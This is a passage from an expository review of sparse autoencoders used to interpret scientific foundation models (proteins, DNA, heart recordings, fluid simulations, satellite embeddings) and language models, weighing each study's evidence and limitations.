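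Biologists have databases that record what parts of many proteins do. If a feature is active on the amino acids that a database lists as zinc-binding, and on few others, it probably tracks zinc binding. But if a feature matches nothing in the database, it could be noise or something that biologists have not recorded. The records are also sparse in some areas. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that by 2025 one standard collection held only about 350 motifs, short patterns that recur in proteins with the same function. To find a motif by experiment, researchers must first locate regions that share a function and then line up their sequences.

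*PLM-eXplain* describes a method that splits a protein model's embeddings into one part made of hand-crafted features and a compressed remainder that those features do not describe. Any new features would be in the remainder, which still needs interpreting.

### Matching features to a database

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) looked for features in the smallest version of ESM-2, a widely used protein language model. This version has six layers, each of which computes 320 activations for every amino acid.

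1. They ran five million protein sequences through ESM-2 and collected the activations at each layer.
2. For each layer, they trained 20 SAEs with an L1 penalty and different settings. Each SAE had 10,240 directions, 32 times the number of activations. They kept the one whose features best matched known concepts.
3. They rescaled every feature so that its highest value across 50,000 proteins was 1. These proteins came from Swiss-Prot, a database whose entries human curators have reviewed.
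4. They turned the Swiss-Prot annotations into yes-or-no labels for each amino acid. This gave 433 concepts, such as kinds of binding site and domain (a domain is a section of a protein with its own structure or function).
5. For each pair of a feature and a concept, they tried five cut-offs for counting the feature as active and kept the one with the highest F1 score. The pair counted as a match if F1 was above 0.5 on half of the proteins and again on the other half.

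Many good features would have failed on the usual F1 score, because a feature is often more specific than the annotation. One feature was active on only two positions in a domain hundreds of amino acids long. It appeared in all 45 examples of that domain and nowhere else, so its precision was perfect, but its recall was 0.011 and its F1 score 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore calculated recall by domain, counting a domain as found if the feature is active anywhere inside it. This raises the feature's recall and F1 score to 1. A match on this measure means the feature reliably marks some part of the domain, but a person still has to work out which part and why.

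Simon and Zou compared the features with ESM-2's single units and with features from a copy of ESM-2 whose weights they had shuffled. The table gives the highest counts for any layer.

| | Single units | SAE features | SAE features, shuffled ESM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number per layer | 320 | 10,240 | 10,240 |
| Number that match a concept | 46 | 2,548 | 0 |
| Share that match | 14% | 25% | 0% |
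| Different concepts matched | 15 | 143 | 0 |

The study's best-known result is that 2,548 SAE features matched a concept, compared with 46 single units, but much of that gap comes from the size of the dictionary. An SAE feature was less than twice as likely as a single unit to match a concept. Size alone does not produce matches, though, since the equally large dictionaries from the shuffled model had none. Those dictionaries did have hundreds of features for individual amino acids, which an SAE can evidently pick up from the input without relying on what the model has learned.

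About 18 features matched each concept on average. Some divide a concept more finely than the database does. For example, three features were active in slightly different places around the binding site of kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules. But about two-thirds of the 433 concepts had no matching feature in any given layer. The model may not represent them, or the SAE may have missed them. A revised version of *InterPLM* reports substantially more interpretable concepts in an ESM-2 with 650 million parameters than in the one with 8 million.

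As with probes, a match does not show that the model uses the feature. Simon and Zou tested this directly for the collagen pattern, in which glycine recurs at every third position. Three features were active on these glycines. They took a short sequence with one glycine and a hidden amino acid three places later, and raised the three features at the glycine only. This increased the predicted probability of glycine at the hidden position. Raising features for glycine in general changed the prediction only at the altered position. This is good evidence that the model uses the three features to continue the pattern. Simon and Zou chose the pattern because it is simple enough to measure, and they concede that more complex concepts are harder to test this way.

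### A missing annotation

One feature activated on a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a motif shared by a family of enzymes. Swiss-Prot listed the motif in all but one of the proteins that strongly activated the feature, so the activation on the remaining protein was scored as a false positive.

Simon and Zou found that the sequence around the active position closely resembled the labelled Nudix boxes. InterPro, a separate database, listed a Nudix motif in the protein, so the feature was evidently right and the Swiss-Prot entry was incomplete. Another feature pointed to a missing label for a domain in protein-cutting enzymes, and InterPro again listed the domain. Because of missing labels like these, some features are more precise than their scores suggest.

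InterPro confirmed that the protein contains the motif, but not that the motif is at the position the feature marked. Because InterPro already listed the motif, the discovery was new only relative to Swiss-Prot. Scientists who reviewed *InterPLM* on PREreview asked why nobody had annotated the protein and whether BLAST, the standard tool for finding similar sequences, would have given the same answer. If so, a biologist could have added the missing annotation without a neural network.

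In a third case, a feature was active in enzymes that transfer sugars, next to the places where they bind the sugar-carrying molecule UDP and a magnesium ion. Most of the proteins that activated it had no binding sites marked in Swiss-Prot. Simon and Zou used the marked sites in one protein to propose sites in the others, and said these proposals would need further validation.

### Describing features that match nothing

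Swiss-Prot concepts matched fewer than a fifth of the features across ESM-2's layers. To describe the others too, Simon and Zou gave a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a table of proteins that activated a feature to different degrees, along with the active positions and each protein's Swiss-Prot entry. Claude wrote a description and used it to predict how strongly other proteins would activate the feature. Over 1,200 features, the median correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.72. The descriptions were nearly as accurate for features that matched a Swiss-Prot concept poorly as for the rest.

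In this test, Claude predicted only the highest value in each protein, so a description that named the right family but the wrong part of the chain could still score well. Claude also had the new proteins' Swiss-Prot entries, which include text about their function. The score therefore shows that the descriptions fit what biologists have already written about these proteins, and it might be lower for proteins that nobody has studied.

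Gujral, Bafna and colleagues at MIT used a similar approach in a 2025 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to MIT News' *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*, their SAE expanded a representation of 480 numbers to about 20,000, and Claude compared the resulting features with the known properties of each protein. Claude described one feature as representing proteins that move ions or amino acids across the cell's outer membrane. The features most often corresponded to protein families and to certain functions, including several metabolic processes. Simon and Zou had released a study using SAEs on protein language models in December 2024, although MIT News calls the MIT study the first to do so. Gujral expects that people could learn new biology from such models "at some point", when the models are much more powerful.

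One scientist quoted by Lius in *Researchers Decode How Protein Language Models Think, Making AI More Transparent* objected to this use of language models, saying that an AI was interpreting another AI and that we would then need more AI to interpret the result. Some features may also have no correct one-line description. Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out in *ProtSAE* that features from protein SAEs can still mix several concepts. They address this by guiding the SAE towards known meanings during training, which is less useful for finding unknown meanings.

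### Fluent descriptions and coherent features

*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, August 2026) separates three questions that a single score usually combines: whether the inputs that activate a feature have anything in common, whether a language model can describe it, and whether the description makes correct predictions. The paper uses an SAE with 2,048 directions to study Boltz-1, an open-source model that predicts the 3D structure of proteins and other molecules.

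For the first question, the researchers used intruder detection, a test from *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* that doesn't need a description of the feature. A language model judge receives five stretches of protein, each 33 amino acids long. Four of them activate the feature, and the judge has to pick the one that doesn't. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. They counted a feature as interpretable if the judge was right at least half the time, and 17 of 141 features passed.

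The judge's accuracy depended heavily on how long its answers could be. Jedryszek and Crook tested it on 20 control features that each detect a single amino acid. It was right only 17 per cent of the time when limited to very short answers, but 97 per cent of the time when it could write longer ones. Without these controls, the researchers might have concluded that almost nothing in Boltz-1 was interpretable.

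Testing the 141 features cost $28.76, or about 20 cents each. The cost per feature is roughly a thousand times what Paulo and colleagues estimated for writing a description. Intruder detection took about 40 questions per feature. At the same rate, testing the whole dictionary would cost about $420, which is affordable, but SAEs for larger models can have millions of features.

Jedryszek and Crook tried two ways to choose which features to test. The first looked for features that also appeared in two more SAEs trained from different random starting points, on the theory that such features are more likely to be interpretable. The second used only the original SAE and kept features for which one kind of amino acid made up at least half of the active positions.

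| Features tested | Number tested | Number that passed | Tests per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 141 | 17 | 8.3 |
| Those that recur in other SAEs | 17 | 9 | 1.9 |
| Those active mostly on one amino acid | 25 | 14 | 1.8 |

The first filter lowered the cost per passing feature from $1.69 to $0.33, not counting the cost of training two more SAEs, which would probably exceed the savings on so few features. It also removed four of the five passing features that marked functional sites, such as zinc-binding positions, while the simpler filter removed only one.

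The simple filter worked so well partly because of a weakness in the judge. A rule that looked only at the highlighted amino acids, and picked the stretch with the most unusual mix, was right in 36 per cent of all trials. The judge was right in 34 per cent, even though it also had the names of the proteins and some of their annotations. In 150 trials, the most common highlighted amino acid was the same in the intruder as in the other stretches, so the judge had to use the context, and it was right in only 15 per cent of these. Passing the test therefore showed mainly that a feature tended to activate on one kind of amino acid, a real property that biologists could have found by counting letters.

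Jedryszek and Crook tested each description by turning it into a prediction that they could check against databases and predicted structures. If a feature "fires on zinc-coordination residues", for example, it should be active at known zinc-binding sites more often than elsewhere. The comparison has to be with the same kinds of amino acid. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 amino acids, including 2,000 cysteines, and the only ones that bind zinc are 100 of the cysteines. A feature that is active on every cysteine and nothing else would be at a zinc site 5 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for amino acids in general, so it would look 50 times better than chance. But 5 per cent of all cysteines bind zinc, so the feature gives no information about zinc binding beyond identifying cysteines.

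All 17 descriptions were right about the amino acid, as expected, since the language model that wrote them had seen the highlighted letters. Their claims about the context held in only 11 of the 16 cases that the researchers could test. The other five descriptions were just as fluent, but each was partly unsupported, although for some of them there may have been too little data to show a real effect.

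The best results were for specific sites. Four features were active at zinc-binding sites 6 to 13 times as often as expected for the amino acids involved. One of them had failed intruder detection, with 42 per cent correct, so a feature can fail this coherence test and still have an accurate description. Another feature was active on nine of the 23 examples of a three-letter kinase motif in the data, and on no other histidine in proteins with that motif. Biologists know all of these sites well. Jedryszek and Crook caution that they examined one layer of one model with one judge, that they proposed the simple filter after seeing the results on the same features, and that nobody has yet shown that Boltz-1 uses the features.

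### Heat stability and viral DNA

A measured property of the protein can help when the database has no entry, as click counts did for headlines. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* (2026) applies this idea to nanobodies, small antibody fragments that are more useful as drugs and laboratory tools if they withstand heat. The researchers fine-tuned a protein language model to predict the temperature at which a nanobody unfolds, then trained an SAE on its embeddings. Predictions from the SAE features were as good as those made without the SAE.

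Some of the features that correlated with high melting temperatures marked known causes of stability, including disulfide bonds, which join two parts of the protein chain. Others marked amino acids that nobody had previously linked to stability. The correlation does not show that these amino acids stabilise the nanobodies, because they might be common in a family that is stable for another reason. Experts also had to interpret the features by hand.

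In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) also looked for features that predict protein properties. They found that ESM-2 represents a protein with both generic features and features specific to its family. Some of the predictive features had no known function, and the researchers suggest using them as hypotheses about mechanisms biologists have not yet worked out.

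Long stretches of DNA are hard to interpret, even though DNA has only four letters. Evo 2 is a language model trained on genomes from all domains of life. An SAE trained on its activations learned, among other biological features, one that is active on prophages, which are viral DNA inserted into a bacterium's genome. Neither the model nor the SAE was trained with labels showing where the prophages were.

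*LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tests this feature on other genomes. In some genomes it was active almost only on the prophages, but in others it was weakly active throughout or active in a few places unrelated to prophages. The benchmark scores methods by a correlation that is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for chance. The feature averaged 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a neural-network classifier that also uses Evo 2. That is a strong result for a feature learned without labels, but the feature failed on some genomes, and a biologist with a new genome would not know in advance whether it would work there.

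### Fragment length and Alzheimer's disease

Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. Prima Mente, a company that studies brain diseases, trained a foundation model called Pleiades on human DNA, including such fragments. The training data also recorded methylation, the pattern of small chemical tags on DNA that helps control which genes are active. Prima Mente then built a classifier on Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease, using blood samples from 81 people, about half of whom had a diagnosis. Earlier research had linked the disease to changes in methylation, so the researchers expected the classifier to use that signal.

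In January 2026, the company published its findings with Goodfire, an interpretability firm. According to Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, the researchers first trained probes, which could read both methylation and fragment length from the embeddings. They then trained an SAE and estimated how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

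Anyone can compute fragment length without Pleiades, so the researchers could test the idea in a much simpler model. They calculated seven statistics about fragment length, such as the median, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate features. They selected useful features in each of 100 random resamples of the 81 people and kept the 11 features that were selected in at least 90 resamples. They then tested how well a logistic regression on these 11 features identified the people with Alzheimer's in a separate group of 25, who differed from the first group in age and in how doctors had made the diagnosis. The researchers put other types of feature through the same procedure.

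| Features | AUC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated share of DNA from each cell type | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length did better than chance in people who were not in the training data, so the signal is less likely to come only from how one group's samples were collected. But with 25 people, the intervals are wide enough that fragment length may be barely useful or excellent, and its advantage over methylation is uncertain because their intervals overlap so much. The combined model did no better than chance on people with Parkinson's disease (0.51). Goodfire takes this as a hint that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's, but a classifier can also fail on new data because a laboratory prepared the samples differently.

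Cancer researchers already use fragment length for early detection, and Goodfire claims novelty only for using it systematically for Alzheimer's. Somebody who knew the cancer research could have tried this without looking inside Pleiades. The SAE helped by pointing the researchers to fragment length when they had expected methylation to dominate. They acknowledge that they do not know whether fragment length reflects the disease or some other difference between patients and healthy people.

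### Evidence from the laboratory

Laboratory evidence supports features that match existing annotations. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* (2026) uses results from deep mutational scanning, in which biologists make many variants of a protein and measure how well each one works. The researchers trained SAEs on ESM-2's embeddings of normal proteins and picked out features that matched annotations such as "ATP binding site". For each variant with one changed amino acid, they counted the positions where such a feature fell below its normal level. Variants with more of these positions had lost more of their function in the laboratory. The researchers found the features without using laboratory measurements, so the agreement is independent evidence that the features track parts of the protein that matter for its function.

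There is less evidence for features without annotations. Simon and Zou's proposed binding sites, the new stabilising amino acids in nanobodies and the unexplained features that Adams and colleagues found are all hypotheses. Some of the experiments that could test them are standard. A biologist could replace an amino acid at a proposed binding site and measure whether the enzyme still binds UDP, or replace one of the candidate amino acids in a nanobody and see whether it unfolds at a lower temperature. Jedryszek and Crook also expect that descriptions that go beyond existing annotations may need laboratory experiments.

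The Alzheimer's marker is further along. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection* says that experimental validation is under way and that the results will appear in a later publication.

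## Features in heart recordings, fluid simulations and Earth observation

In the Alzheimer's study, researchers could name the useful features because these tracked fragment length, which anyone can compute. Features in models of continuous signals, such as voltages, fluid flows and satellite measurements, also need to be compared with something known outside the model, because a language model cannot read 5,000 voltages the way it reads 40 snippets to describe a text feature. In 2026, three groups trained SAEs on foundation models (large models trained on broad data and reused for many tasks) of such signals. One group named features by their place in the heartbeat, another looked for a quantity from fluid physics, and the third compared features with maps.

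### Naming features by lead and heartbeat

*CADENCE* (Duan, Naik et al., 2026) studies CSFM, a model trained on heart data from about 1.7 million people. CSFM cuts each of the 12 leads of a ten-second electrocardiogram into 100 pieces, and each of its six layers computes 768 activations for every piece. The main SAE was trained on about nine million pieces from 150,000 recordings. It has 8,192 features, of which 128 are active on each piece on average.

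A program names each feature from the eight recordings that activate it most strongly, without using any diagnosis.

1. It adds up the feature's activation in each lead. If one lead has more than half of the total, the feature takes that lead's name. Otherwise it takes the name of a group of related leads, or "global" if at least nine leads are active.
2. It locates the R peak of each heartbeat, the tall spike that appears when the heart's main pumping chambers activate.
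3. It averages the activation over all beats and finds when it is strongest. A maximum at least 0.2 seconds before the R peak means the P wave, when the upper chambers activate. A maximum 0.2 seconds after the peak means the ST segment, and a later one the T wave, when the main chambers recover.

For example, if 60 per cent of a feature's activation is in lead V2 and the feature is strongest a tenth of a second after the R peak, the program labels it a V2 "QRS-terminal" feature. The QRS is the group of sharp deflections around the R peak. Cardiologists look for a notch at the end of the QRS in V2 when they suspect right bundle branch block, a delay in the signal to the right side of the heart.

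The fixed times work less well at some heart rates. A feature counts as "rhythm", with no particular place in the beat, if more than half of its activity falls outside a window from 0.2 seconds before each R peak to 0.6 seconds after it. At 75 beats a minute, the beats are 0.8 seconds apart, so these windows cover the whole recording and no feature can count as "rhythm". A feature that responds to the trembling baseline of a fast, irregular heartbeat could therefore be named after a wave.

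These names give a feature's location but not the shape of the signal there. A decoder that turned a feature back into a waveform could show the shape, much as Ludwig and Mullainathan's generator showed how a face changed with the prediction. Duan and colleagues mention such a generative decoder, but they discarded the decoders that CSFM had used to reconstruct signals during training. The SAE's decoder returns activations rather than voltages. The published pictures are therefore real recordings with the active pieces marked in red.

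The language model GPT-5.4-mini wrote a description of each feature from pictures of eight marked stretches and a summary of the leads and phases. It then used the description to score unmarked stretches from other recordings. Across 1,000 features, the median rank correlation between these scores and the true activations was 0.65. The article states that the model received no report text, but the published prompt includes common report phrases and the best-matching diagnosis. This discrepancy probably matters little, because adding full reports raised the median only from 0.665 to 0.670.

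The score covers only features that were likely to be describable. Duan and colleagues excluded features that were rare, weak, almost always active or spread over many leads. This left 2,991 features, or 46 per cent of those that were not dead. An accurate description may also fit several features. Two of the three published examples share the short name "aVR pre-QRS notch".

### Which heart features matched a diagnosis

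The researchers matched features with diagnoses by calculating how well each feature's highest activation in a recording separated recordings with a diagnosis from those without it. The table gives AUCs for the best single SAE feature, the best of CSFM's 768 units and a probe that combines all the SAE features.

| Diagnosis | Best SAE feature | Best single unit | Probe on all SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
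| Slow heartbeat | 0.984 | 0.957 | 0.991 |
| Left bundle branch block | 0.979 | 0.891 | 0.990 |
| Right bundle branch block | 0.969 | 0.797 | 0.988 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.954 | 0.910 | 0.974 |
| Premature ventricular beats | 0.904 | 0.805 | 0.946 |
| Old or new damage to the lower heart wall | 0.830 | 0.642 | 0.943 |
| Low QRS voltage | 0.712 | 0.654 | 0.874 |
| Thickened left ventricle | 0.684 | 0.631 | 0.875 |

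Across 16 diagnoses, the best SAE features averaged 0.88 and the best units 0.78. The SAE had more than ten times as many candidates, and the researchers picked each winner on the same recordings they scored it on, which gives the SAE some advantage. The labels came from keywords in reports generated by the recording machines, so a match partly means agreement with another program. The results on PTB-XL, which cardiologists labelled, are better evidence. Without retraining, the best SAE features averaged 0.825 on its broad diagnostic classes, compared with 0.720 for the best units.

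The two weakest matches in the table both depend largely on how high the voltages are. Preprocessing for CSFM rescales each lead to a common spread, which removes the absolute voltage. This probably explains the weak matches, although the probes show that many features together still carry useful information.

Most features matched no diagnosis, and 459, about 7 per cent of those that were not dead, were selective for a single diagnosis. The rest may be building blocks that several diagnoses share, or patterns that cardiologists have no name for. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that current cardiology limits how they can name features. They did not test whether the unmatched features improve predictions made from standard measurements, which would be one way to find out what hand-made features have missed.

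The researchers did test whether single features control a prediction. They trained a linear predictor of left bundle branch block on CSFM's embeddings and removed the feature that contributed most to its output. The output fell by 0.62, while removing a feature for atrial fibrillation left it unchanged. Most of this result follows from arithmetic. If the predictor computes w·x + b, a feature with strength z and direction d contributes z(w·d), and removing the feature subtracts that amount. The researchers chose the feature with the largest contribution and compared it with one at right angles to w, which contributes nothing. The test therefore provides no evidence that CSFM itself relies on the feature.

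### Looking for whorls in a fluid model

Unlike a heartbeat, a turbulent fluid has no named parts in a fixed order, so physicists describe a flow by quantities they compute from it. In *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) used one such quantity to search for features in Walrus, a 1.3-billion-parameter model that Polymathic AI trained on 19 kinds of physical simulation. Walrus received six snapshots of a flow and predicted the next one. They chose a simple case from its training data, a two-dimensional shear flow, in which neighbouring layers slide past each other and roll up into whorls. Their SAE turned 2,816 activations from the middle of the network into 22,528 features.

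The quantity was enstrophy:

enstrophy = ∫ |ω|² dx

Here ω is the vorticity, which measures how fast the fluid spins at each point, and the integral adds up ω² over the whole flow. Enstrophy is high when the flow has many strong whorls.

For each time step of one reference simulation, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald summed each feature's activation over the whole flow and calculated the rank correlation between these totals and enstrophy. The highest correlation was 0.85. Shuffling the enstrophy values 100 times gave a chance threshold of 0.30. About 10 per cent of the features exceeded this threshold according to the paper's text, but 6 per cent according to one of its figures. They conclude that enstrophy is not distinctive enough to identify the features that matter.

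Slow drift could account for many of these correlations. If enstrophy and a feature's total activation both fall steadily during a simulation, their rank correlation is 1 even if they are otherwise unrelated. Shuffling the time steps removes the drift, so the threshold is probably too low. The researchers also ranked features by what appears to be the rate at which enstrophy changes, which drift affects less. The highest correlation in that ranking was 0.50, barely above a threshold of 0.48.

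Even without drift, a feature's correlation with enstrophy would be a poor guide to its meaning. Enstrophy sums the squared spin over the whole fluid, so it doesn't depend on which way whorls turn or where they are. One feature for clockwise whorls and another for anticlockwise ones could have identical correlations with enstrophy.

Maps of where the features were active looked more promising, but only in the earlier snapshots. At time step 15, the top ten features were active in very similar regions in two simulations with different viscosities. For example, feature 7090 was active in one set of channels between the layers' boundaries, and feature 8245 in the channels between those. In later snapshots, whorls with similar shapes did not reliably activate the same features, and in a third simulation the top features formed hardly any coherent pattern.

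Rosenfeld and Sonnewald consider several explanations. Walrus may distort the flow. Its predictions look right, but they contain too little energy in medium-sized structures and too much in small ones. It may also spread each physical structure over many weakly active features. The problem could instead be the SAE, the choice of layer or the ranking. Accumulated prediction errors are an unlikely cause, because every prediction started from snapshots of the true simulation. The study cannot establish whether Walrus has no stable representation of whorls or the SAE failed to isolate one.

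### Checking features against maps

Features from Earth observation models can be checked by visiting a place or by consulting maps, which already classify most of the land. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) used maps to check features from two models, AlphaEarth and Tessera. Both models turn a year of satellite measurements into an embedding for each ten-metre square of land, with 64 numbers in AlphaEarth and 128 in Tessera. The main SAEs had 1,024 directions, of which an average of 16 were active per square.

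The researchers collected 14 maps that divide land into categories, such as land cover, soil and climate types. They sorted the categories into 20 groups, including water, cropland and wetland. They used AUC to measure how well a feature's strength separated squares inside each category from squares outside it. An AUC of at least 0.65 counted as a match, as did one of 0.35 or less, because a feature can also mark a category by being inactive there. They also had maps of continuous measurements, such as elevation and tree height, but did not use them for this check.

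A typical number in an AlphaEarth embedding matched 12 of the 20 groups, so it was highly polysemantic. Of the features from one trained SAE, 8 per cent matched exactly one group and 80 per cent matched none. An SAE with a fixed random dictionary, a comparison borrowed from work on language models, did equally well. Of its features, 89 per cent matched at most one group. It had 234 features that matched at least one group, compared with 136 in the trained SAE.

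The reason is that rarely active features can hardly match anything. Suppose that a feature is active on a share p of a category's squares and nowhere else. A random square from the category then has a higher value than a random outside square with probability p, and otherwise they tie:

AUC = p + (1 − p)/2 = 0.5 + p/2

To reach an AUC of 0.65, a feature must be active on at least 30 per cent of the category, but the average feature is active on only 1.6 per cent of all squares. If orchards made up 5 per cent of a map's "tree cover", a feature that identified orchards perfectly would have an AUC of 0.525 and count as matching no category. The 80 per cent of features that matched no category therefore probably include good features that are more specific than the maps' categories.

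The trained SAEs did reconstruct AlphaEarth's embeddings better than the random dictionary, leaving 2.7 per cent of the variation unexplained compared with 22 per cent. However, accurate reconstruction does not show what the features mean, so the maps remain the main evidence for that. The maps contain errors, some contradict each other, and one widely used map shows the land in 2021, while the embeddings describe 2024. AlphaEarth was also trained partly on map labels, so its agreement with maps is not fully independent evidence. Tessera, which was trained on satellite data alone, gave largely consistent results.

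Benson and colleagues also looked for subtypes within a coarse category. They picked three features that were active mainly on trees and shrubs, and found the 2,000 places where each was strongest. For one feature, 80 per cent of these places had a tropical rainforest climate. For another, 91 per cent had a subarctic or continental one. These matches don't establish that the features represent forest types, because climate changes gradually from place to place and any feature active in only one region will tend to match that region's climate. When the researchers divided forests into random compact areas, these areas matched the climate and vegetation maps about as well as the features did. Field data would be needed to show whether the features distinguish kinds of vegetation or only regions.

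A different test used the measurement maps to check whether SAE features could predict when a model trained in one region would fail in another. For tree height, the features ranked the model's errors better than the raw AlphaEarth embedding did in 77 of 88 trials, but a random sparse code helped just as much. The features did not help for elevation.

### Models that scientists can read from the start

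Rosenfeld and Sonnewald suggest that scientists may need to start from simpler, interpretable models instead of taking apart billion-parameter ones afterwards. AI systems could help to write these simpler models. *Teaching AI to build scientific models* (Macke, Gedon and Wahl, 2026), published in November, discusses how AI is beginning to change the way scientists build and interpret models. It covers how to constrain a model, then how to build it and how to interpret it.

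The simulations that Walrus learned from show what a readable model looks like. They follow an equation for the velocity u:

∂u/∂t = −u·∇u − ∇p + νΔu

The left side is the change in velocity over time. On the right, the first term describes how the flow carries its own motion along, the second how differences in pressure p push the fluid, and the third how viscosity ν evens out differences in speed. A physicist knows what it means to change ν, but none of the features the SAE found in Walrus had such a definite role.

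An AI system that wrote models of this kind could propose terms, fit numbers such as ν to data and revise the equation where its predictions failed. The resulting equation could fit the data and still be wrong. For example, side-by-side streams of fluid flowing in alternate directions might lose speed at a rate of 0.04 per second in an experiment. Viscosity slows such streams at a rate of νk², where k is larger for narrower streams. Friction with the bottom of the tank slows them at a rate μ, whatever their width. If k is 2, at least three models fit perfectly: viscosity alone, friction alone, and a combination of the two.

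| Model | ν | μ | Rate at k = 2 | Predicted rate at k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viscosity only | 0.01 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Friction only | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Both | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

Every term in these models has a clear meaning, but at most one of the models can be right. A second experiment with narrower streams would distinguish between them. If the system could not use a friction term, it would report a viscosity ν of 0.01 even if the true value were 0.005, because ν would include the effect of friction. Concept scores in a bottleneck model leak in much the same way when a concept is missing from the list.

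Scientists using an SAE can be mistaken about what the model does, because a feature may match a diagnosis, a drifting total or a climate zone without meaning what the match suggests. If the model is an explicit equation, they can work out exactly what it does, but it may still describe nature incorrectly.

The two approaches also need experts for different things. Interpreting an SAE requires labels, maps or formulas to compare its features with, and then specialists to examine the features that match none of them. For an explicit model, experts have to decide which processes the equation may include, and later design an experiment that distinguishes between rival equations.

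They may also have to judge whether a correct result is worth having. In *Claude-shaped science*, Schwartz (2026) describes this problem in work that involved exact calculations rather than fitting a model to data. Anthropic's Claude found uses for the same calculations in ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields. At first, many of these connections were correct but scientifically unremarkable, so Schwartz worked with specialists to steer the project towards questions that mattered in their fields.

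Explicit models are easiest to write where a few known processes produce the data, as in a shear flow. A short equation is much harder to imagine for identifying an orchard from a year of satellite measurements, or making a diagnosis from 60,000 voltages. For such tasks, scientists may have to keep using large networks and look for the features inside them.

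## The internal features of language models

Language models are an extreme case of a large network that no short equation can replace. People had maps of land and names for the waves of a heartbeat, but no names for what a language model computes between reading a prompt and choosing the next word. For each token, the model keeps a list of several thousand numbers, called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. Much of what a layer adds comes from its neurons, the hidden units in a part of the layer called the MLP. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, and adds a fixed list of numbers multiplied by that activation to the residual stream.

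Neurons were the natural candidates for features, but most looked polysemantic. Many researchers blamed superposition and trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to undo it. In 2026, researchers disagreed about how far to trust SAE features, and some argued that neurons had been interpretable all along.

### Why a network might mix its concepts

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data. They found that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons when the concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. It does this through superposition, in which each concept is a direction across shared neurons.

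*God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates the idea with two neurons that represent five concepts. Each concept has a direction that points to one corner of a regular pentagon, with "dog", "apple" and "heart" at three consecutive corners. To detect a concept, the network takes the dot product of the activations and that concept's direction, subtracts 0.31, and counts the concept as present if the result is above zero.

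- If the input contains only a dog, the products are 1 for "dog", 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. Only "dog" survives the subtraction.
- If the input contains a dog and a heart, the two directions partly cancel and their sum points exactly at "apple". The products are 0.19 for "dog", 0.62 for "apple" and 0.19 for "heart", so the network detects an apple and nothing else.

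The arrangement works only if such collisions are rare. If each of the five concepts appears independently in 1 per cent of inputs, 4.9 per cent of inputs contain at least one concept and 0.1 per cent contain two or more. Collisions therefore cause errors in at most one in 50 of the inputs that contain any concept. If each concept appeared in half of the inputs, 81 per cent would contain two or more. Real networks have room for many more concepts than the pentagon does, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows very quickly with the number of neurons.

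In the pentagon, each neuron responds to nearly every concept. However, *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Two neurons could represent two concepts with the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons would then respond to both concepts, even though each concept could have had its own neuron.

### Early results with sparse autoencoders

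If a network uses superposition, a dictionary of directions should be easier to interpret than its neurons. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues tested this in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), using a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. An annotator scored each neuron and SAE feature out of 14 for how clear and consistent its meaning was. The median neuron scored 0, which meant that the annotator could not form any hypothesis about it, while the median SAE feature scored 12. Some features were active on Arabic text, others on citations in scientific papers. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) described such features as largely universal across models, and said that changing the size of the dictionary changes the resolution at which we see the model.

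In 2024, researchers trained SAEs on much larger models, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. One of the SAEs for Claude had 34 million directions. Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and amplified it to make a chatbot that mentioned the bridge in its answers.

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a close relative of the SAE to study how a model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it" and the second with "rabbit". According to Peng and colleagues, a feature for "rabbit" and another for words that rhyme with "it" were already active when the model had written only the first line, so it had evidently planned the rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues confirmed this by intervening in the model.

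### Simpler methods did better on known concepts

None of these studies tested whether SAEs outperform methods that need less compute. Two teams tested this in 2025, and Peng and colleagues, who favour SAEs, summarise both studies in their position paper.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues assembled 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. For each task they trained one classifier on the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B at the last token of the text, and another on the features that an SAE computed from the same activations. They also tried tasks with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. The SAE classifier did not outperform the activation classifier in any of these settings.

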